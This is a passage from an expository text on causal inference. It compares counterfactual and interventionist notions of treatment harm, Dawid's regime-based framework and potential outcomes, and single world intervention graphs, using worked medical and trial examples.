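The dispute over this example disappears when the patient's preference is known. Men who would choose the drug should get it, men who would avoid it should not, and 70% survive. In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) distinguish counterfactual harm, where a treated patient would have done better untreated, from interventionist harm, where a doctor treats a patient although similar patients do worse on average with treatment. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they note that the drug raises the death rate by 70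 percentage points among men who would avoid it and lowers it by 70 points among men who would choose it. They also prove that combined data from a trial and a survey imply some counterfactual harm if and only if they imply that treatment worsens the average outcome among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

This theorem undermines the claim that only counterfactual reasoning can detect a harmful treatment. It does not settle how to weigh harm against benefit when doctors can't tell which patients are which. Mueller and Pearl's simplest example, in which the drug also relieves pain, isolates this disagreement. They expect patients to accept the drug readily if it affects nobody's survival, but many to refuse it if it saves 10% and kills 10%. In both cases, though, a patient's risk of death is 10% with or without the drug. Someone who wants only to survive and avoid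 pain should take it. Refusing makes sense only if a death the drug causes is worse than a death it could have prevented.

Some researchers defend this preference as an interpretation of "first, do no harm". Sarvet and Stensrud reply that policies based on it will generally lead to more deaths. They add that nobody can check whether such a policy has achieved its aim, because nobody observes which deaths the treatment caused.

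Others question whether the preference is coherent. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares three hypothetical options for latent tuberculosis. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively resistant infection, multidrug-resistant infection, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without them.

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent infection |
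| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant infection, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get multidrug-resistant infection, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one would help at least as many patients as it would hurt. Strong antibiotics give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. But no treatment gives at least two thirds a better outcome than weak antibiotics, so the doctor can switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment. Ranking treatments by the average value of their outcomes never produces such a cycle.

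Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that a preference about harm can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, if it applies to the whole set of potential outcomes. Preferences can become circular when someone compares only two options at a time and ignores the outcomes of the rest.

Koch and colleagues also answer an objection from Gelman and Mikhaeil about Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, someone who gives a life saved by the safer gun half as much credit as a life saved by the deadlier gun will choose the deadlier gun, which is absurd. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to bail. Suppose a sixth of defendants would be rearrested if released freely and a seventh if a judge set cash bail.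 If these outcomes are again independent, bail prevents rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes it for 12%. A judge might reasonably care more about the people whom bail harms. The example is not decisive, because a judge who counted bail itself as a burden could also prefer release without considering individual effects.

Koch and colleagues' defense shows that such preferences can be coherent, but not that investigators can find out which treatment they favor. A trial always identifies the average value of a treatment if the utility is additive, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome. Counting a patient hurt as twice as bad as a patient helped is good, with no value either way for everyone else, is not additive. In the running example, the net value of treating everyone would be

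(0.6 − t) − 2 × (0.4 − t) = t − 0.2,

which can be anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Under monotonicity it is 0.2 and the doctor should treat, but the trial alone does not settle the decision.

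## Stating the assumptions without counterfactual variables

The running example includes t, the unknown share of patients who would recover whether or not they were treated, only because each patient has two potential outcomes. Philip Dawid has long argued that causal inference would be better off without potential outcomes. The example can be described without t by giving its two recovery rates, 60% if everyone is treated and 40% if nobody is.

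Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes, and that conclusions may depend on assumptions about them that nobody can check. The clearest example is an assumption about the joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1). Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, calls the dependence between them unknowable and, fortunately, irrelevant, and compares it with ordinary statistics. A statistician may consider how tosses of a coin would be distributed if its unknown probability of landing heads were 0.5 or 0.7, but nobody defines a separate toss for each probability and asks how the two are correlated.

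The journal printed seven comments with the 2000 paper. In one, Pearl (2000) replied that ordinary facts about people can produce a joint distribution. For example, if people with a certain gene recover only with the drug and everyone else recovers either way, the share of people with the gene determines how often each pair of outcomes occurs. Robins and Sander Greenland wrote another comment. In *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, Greenland (2005) later called Dawid a moderate among the opponents of counterfactuals. He considered Dawid's devices "isomorphic to counterfactuals", with the difference mostly in labeling and emphasis.

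Dawid also called joint potential outcomes fatalistic, since they seem to fix in advance each person's outcome under every treatment. But potential outcomes need not be deterministic, as Höfler (2005) points out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, because a model can give each person a probability distribution for the outcome under each treatment.

### Regimes

Dawid's alternative, presented in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2020), starts with him imagining that he has a headache and must decide whether to take aspirin. Like Ann in the earlier example, he needs only the distribution of outcomes with aspirin and the distribution without it. He calls these distributions hypothetical rather than counterfactual because he hasn't yet made the choice, so neither option contradicts a known fact. He can estimate them from other people's headaches if he regards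 those people as similar to himself.

The outcome is a single variable, Y, whose distribution may differ between regimes. A regime indicator, F, records whether anyone intervenes. T* is the natural value of treatment, previously written A, and T is the treatment a person actually gets.

| F | What happens | Treatment applied |
|---|---|---|
| idle | People take whatever treatment they would naturally take | T = T* |
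| 1 | Someone imposes the treatment | T = 1 |
| 0 | Someone withholds the treatment | T = 0 |

F has no probability distribution, because it represents a choice rather than a random event. A variable is independent of F if its distribution is the same in every regime.

Observational records come from the idle regime, but a decision requires the distributions under F = 1 and F = 0. A causal assumption in this approach is therefore a claim that some distribution stays the same between regimes. Such claims are the only causal content of Dawid's graphs. An arrow from one ordinary variable to another doesn't by itself mean that the first causes the second, since they might share a common cause.

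### Dawid's two conditions

For one treatment and one outcome, the model with T* consists of two conditions:

T* ⊥ F,

Y ⊥ (T*, F) | T.

The condition T* ⊥ F means that intervening doesn't change which treatment people were about to take. This is reasonable if their natural treatment is settled before the intervention. It could fail if people changed their plans after hearing that a clinic was about to give everyone the drug.

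The condition on Y combines two assumptions, as Richardson and Robins show by listing the cases it covers. In the running example, people who get the treatment (T = 1) can belong to any of three groups:

| Regime | Natural treatment, T* | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 60%, from the records |
| Treatment imposed | 1 | not in the records |
| Treatment imposed | 0 | not in the records (r₁) |

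The condition requires all three rates to be equal. If the top two are equal, imposing the treatment on people who were going to take it anyway doesn't change how many recover. This is consistency between distributions:

P(Y = y | T* = a, F = idle) = P(Y = y | T* = a, F = a).

If the bottom two are equal, people who would have taken the treatment and people who would not have done equally well when someone imposes it. This is ignorability:

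Y ⊥ T* | F = a.

The two-line proof for randomized trials carries over without potential outcomes:

P(Y = y | F = a) = P(Y = y | T* = a, F = a), by ignorability,

= P(Y = y | T* = a, F = idle), by consistency between distributions.

The proof doesn't use T* ⊥ F, but the bounds that hold without ignorability do, because they weight treated and untreated patients by their shares in the records. That weighting is correct only if intervening leaves the distribution of T* unchanged.

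Dawid uses T* to justify his assumptions and then removes it from the model. What remains is

Y ⊥ F | T,

which means that people who get a given treatment have the same distribution of outcomes whether they came to it naturally or someone imposed it.

### The supplement maker's trial

Richardson and Robins use a story to explain why they object to removing T*. A manufacturer of dietary supplements finds in an observational study that regular users have less "bad" cholesterol than other people. It hires a company to run a randomized trial and makes clear that further business depends on confirming this result. The company runs the trial without blinding and alters the software that measures cholesterol so that the results match those of the observational study.

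Suppose the supplement does nothing and half of people would use it if left to choose. Suppose also that these people have an average cholesterol level of 120, compared with 140 for everyone else, because they have healthier diets. A trial with unaltered readings would find an average of 130 in both arms. The company's software subtracts 10 from every reading in the supplement arm and adds 10 to every reading in the other arm.

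| | Natural users (T* = 1) | Natural non-users (T* = 0) | Average for those on the supplement | Average for those not on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational study | 120 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| Trial, supplement arm | 110 | 130 | 120 | – |
| Trial, no-supplement arm | 130 | 150 | – | 140 |

If the rest of each distribution matches too, Y ⊥ F | T holds. It would also hold if the trial were honest, there were no confounding, and the supplement really lowered cholesterol by 20 points. A theory with only Y, T and F describes both situations the same way.

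With T* in the model, the two situations differ. In the rigged trial's supplement arm, natural users average 110 and natural non-users 130, so ignorability fails. Consistency between distributions fails too, because natural users who take the supplement average 120 outside the trial and 110 in it. Richardson and Robins object that without T* the theory provides no way to express what is wrong. This is a separate problem from an analyst being fooled because they knew nothing of the fraud, which could happen with any method.

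Dawid replies that the description of each regime should serve this purpose. In the rigged trial, F = 1 means taking the supplement and having the software lower the reading. Someone facing both, however implausible, could rightly use the observational data to predict their reading, so Dawid does not consider the independence spurious. A trial in which F = 1 meant only taking the supplement would be a different problem, even though the same graph could represent it.

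This is a fair defense of Y ⊥ F | T as a guide to a precisely described decision. But it describes the difference between the two trials only in words, whereas a model with T* also expresses it as an independence that fails. An investigator trying to justify the assumption has to think about why people take the supplement, and Dawid agrees that T* is extremely useful for this.

### Translating between the two approaches

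With T* included, most statements about potential outcomes have a direct translation.

| Potential outcomes | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Natural treatment A | T* |
| Observed distribution of A and Y | Distribution of T* and Y when F is idle |
| Distribution of A and Y(a) | Distribution of T* and Y when F = a |
| Consistency: Y = Y(a) if A = a | Among people with T* = a, Y has the same distribution when F is idle as when F = a |
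| Ignorability: A ⊥ Y(a) | Y ⊥ T* given F = a |
| Effect on the treated: E[Y(1) − Y(0) given A = 1] | E[Y given T* = 1, F = 1] − E[Y given T* = 1, F = 0] |
| Individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0) | None |
| Joint distribution of Y(0) and Y(1) | None |

The translation in the consistency row is inexact, because the left version is about individuals and the right version is about distributions.

Richardson and Robins extend this correspondence to systems of variables. They keep T* and leave out T, because T* and F determine it. On a SWIG, the random half of a split treatment then corresponds to T*, the fixed half to a setting of F, and Y(a) to Y in the regime F = a. They prove that the resulting theory has the same structure as their own. It also requires fewer conditions than Dawid's, with one for each variable plus consistency. Dawid's requires one for each variable and two more for each treatment,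 so a system of four variables, two of them treatments, requires eight.

Dawid accepts that the two theories are essentially isomorphic, although he corrects several of the proofs. He still prefers to keep T and drop T*. He argues that an analyst can define the effect on the treated without T*, using an unobserved covariate U that accounts for all confounding. The analyst finds the treatment effect at each value of U, then averages these effects over the people who take the treatment when nobody intervenes. This gives the same answer as the definition with T*.

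*Single World Intervention Graphs as Distributions* (Bartels, 2026) develops a suggestion from the 2013 working paper that introduced SWIGs. It treats a SWIG as representing two distributions over the same variables, one for the observed data and one for the data under intervention. Each person has both a natural and an imposed treatment. The two treatments always agree in the observed data, while under intervention the imposed treatment is fixed and the natural one still varies. Consistency means that the two distributions are the same among people whose natural and imposed treatments agree.

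Bartels uses this to derive front-door adjustment in a new way. In the earlier antibiotic example, the usual derivation imagines an intervention that clears the infection directly. Bartels needs only an intervention on the antibiotic:

1. If everyone gets the antibiotic, the infection clears in 80% of patients.
2. Once we know whether the infection cleared and whether a patient would naturally have taken the antibiotic, the imposed antibiotic has no further bearing on the return to work.
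3. For patients who would not have taken it, the analyst can therefore replace the imposed antibiotic with no antibiotic. Their natural and imposed treatments now agree, so consistency allows the analyst to use the recorded rates of 82% if the infection cleared and 52% if it did not.
4. Averaging these with the rates of 58% and 28% for natural users gives 70% and 40%, and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, as before.

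This avoids having to say what it would mean to clear an infection without giving a drug. Bartels calls the independence in step 2 new, but Richardson and Robins had already read a closely related one, which omits the natural treatment, from the same kind of graph. The derivation depends on keeping the natural treatment in the model, which favors Richardson and Robins's version over Dawid's.

### Consistency for individuals or for distributions

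Consistency between distributions is weaker than the individual version and can hold without it. Suppose pharmacies sell one batch of a drug and a trial uses another. Each batch cures 60% of patients, but some patients would recover with only one of them. A patient who bought the drug might have had a different outcome in the trial, so Y does not equal the trial's Y(1) for everyone. But the recovery rates are the same, and the average effect depends only on those rates.

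Dawid weakens SUTVA in the same way. His version requires only that the distribution of a person's outcome, not its value, be unaffected by other people's treatments. The earlier vaccination example still violates this assumption.

Richardson and Robins prove their own theorems with consistency between distributions, to show that they need nothing stronger, but they find it "unclear what is gained" by assuming only this. For a binary treatment, writing the weaker assumption in potential outcomes requires three outcome variables, Y, Y(0) and Y(1), whereas under individual consistency Y is determined by Y(0), Y(1) and the treatment. Richardson and Robins also question Dawid's reasons for keeping the regimes separate. If T* is settled before anyone decides whether to intervene, it is the same variable in every regime, and they see no reason why Y under different regimes could not also have a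 joint distribution. Dawid answers that the extra structure adds nothing to the analysis, and that SWIGs add far more variables than his approach does.

The weaker assumption is less useful for questions about individuals. In the table of ten patients, individual consistency let us copy a treated patient's recorded outcome into the Y(1) column. With consistency between distributions alone, both columns would be blank, and we would know only the proportion of treated patients who recovered. Methods that predict the effect on a trial participant from one known and one unknown potential outcome would then have two unknown outcomes.

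Both of Dawid's conditions can hold when individual consistency fails. Suppose the supplement company committed a more thorough fraud, in which its software ignored the blood samples and gave everyone in the supplement arm a random reading from users in the observational study, and everyone in the other arm a random reading from non-users. Readings within each arm would then be unrelated to T*, and natural users in the supplement arm would have the same distribution of readings as users outside the trial. Both conditions would therefore hold, even if the supplement were useless. Individual consistency would fail, because a natural user's reading in the supplement arm would generally differ from the one they would have had outside the trial. Investigators could not detect this failure from the readings and would have to inspect the software.

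### Questions that need potential outcomes

Some problems fit Dawid's language better. Suppose a diagnostic device has the same probability of a positive result in every hospital, given whether the patient has the disease. If T is the disease, Y the test result and F the hospital, this assumption is Y ⊥ F | T. Nobody intervenes, so a natural value of treatment has no role, and Dawid says no SWIG represents the problem.

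Other questions cannot be stated in terms of regimes, such as how many patients a treatment harms, whether the aspirin cured Ann's headache, and how a smoker would fare with the hypertension status they would have had after quitting. Assumptions such as monotonicity can't be stated either, even when there are good biological reasons to believe them. Dawid concedes that potential outcomes "seem unavoidable" for counterfactual questions about what would have happened in a particular case, but argues that they are unnecessary for predicting the effects of interventions, which he considers by far their most common use. He and Senn relied on the same distinction when they argued that treatment decisions don't require individual effects.

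*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) proposes a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. Pearl gives counterfactuals meaning by adding unobserved variables to a probabilistic model until it is deterministic. Dawid doubts that such variables always correspond to anything real. Beckers agrees with Dawid and argues that even simple settings produce probabilistic models that no realistic variables can make deterministic. But Beckers does not conclude that counterfactuals are meaningless in such models.

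His solution applies to causally complete models, which include every cause of every outcome variable, even causes that affect only one of them. Any remaining variation is pure chance, so he assumes that a person's potential outcomes are independent of each other given the causes in the model. Beckers notes that Dawid himself has suggested this idea several times.

If treatment were the only cause of recovery in the running example, t would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The treatment would help 36% of patients and hurt 16%, and the probability that it caused a treated patient's recovery would be 0.36/0.6 = 60%.

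These answers are very sensitive to omitted causes. In the severity example, the recovery rates would be 60% if everyone took the drug and 45% if nobody did. The next table shows the results of applying the independence assumption with and without severity in the model.

| | Helped | Hurt | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity left out | 33% | 18% | 0.15 |
| Severity included | 28% | 13% | 0.15 |

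In a randomized trial, omitting severity would not bias the average effect, but it would give the wrong shares of patients helped and hurt. Accounting for any further cause of recovery could change those shares again. Beckers acknowledges that complete models may be very hard to find. He considers computer programs and manufacturing processes the most promising cases, because people built them and can know what goes into them.
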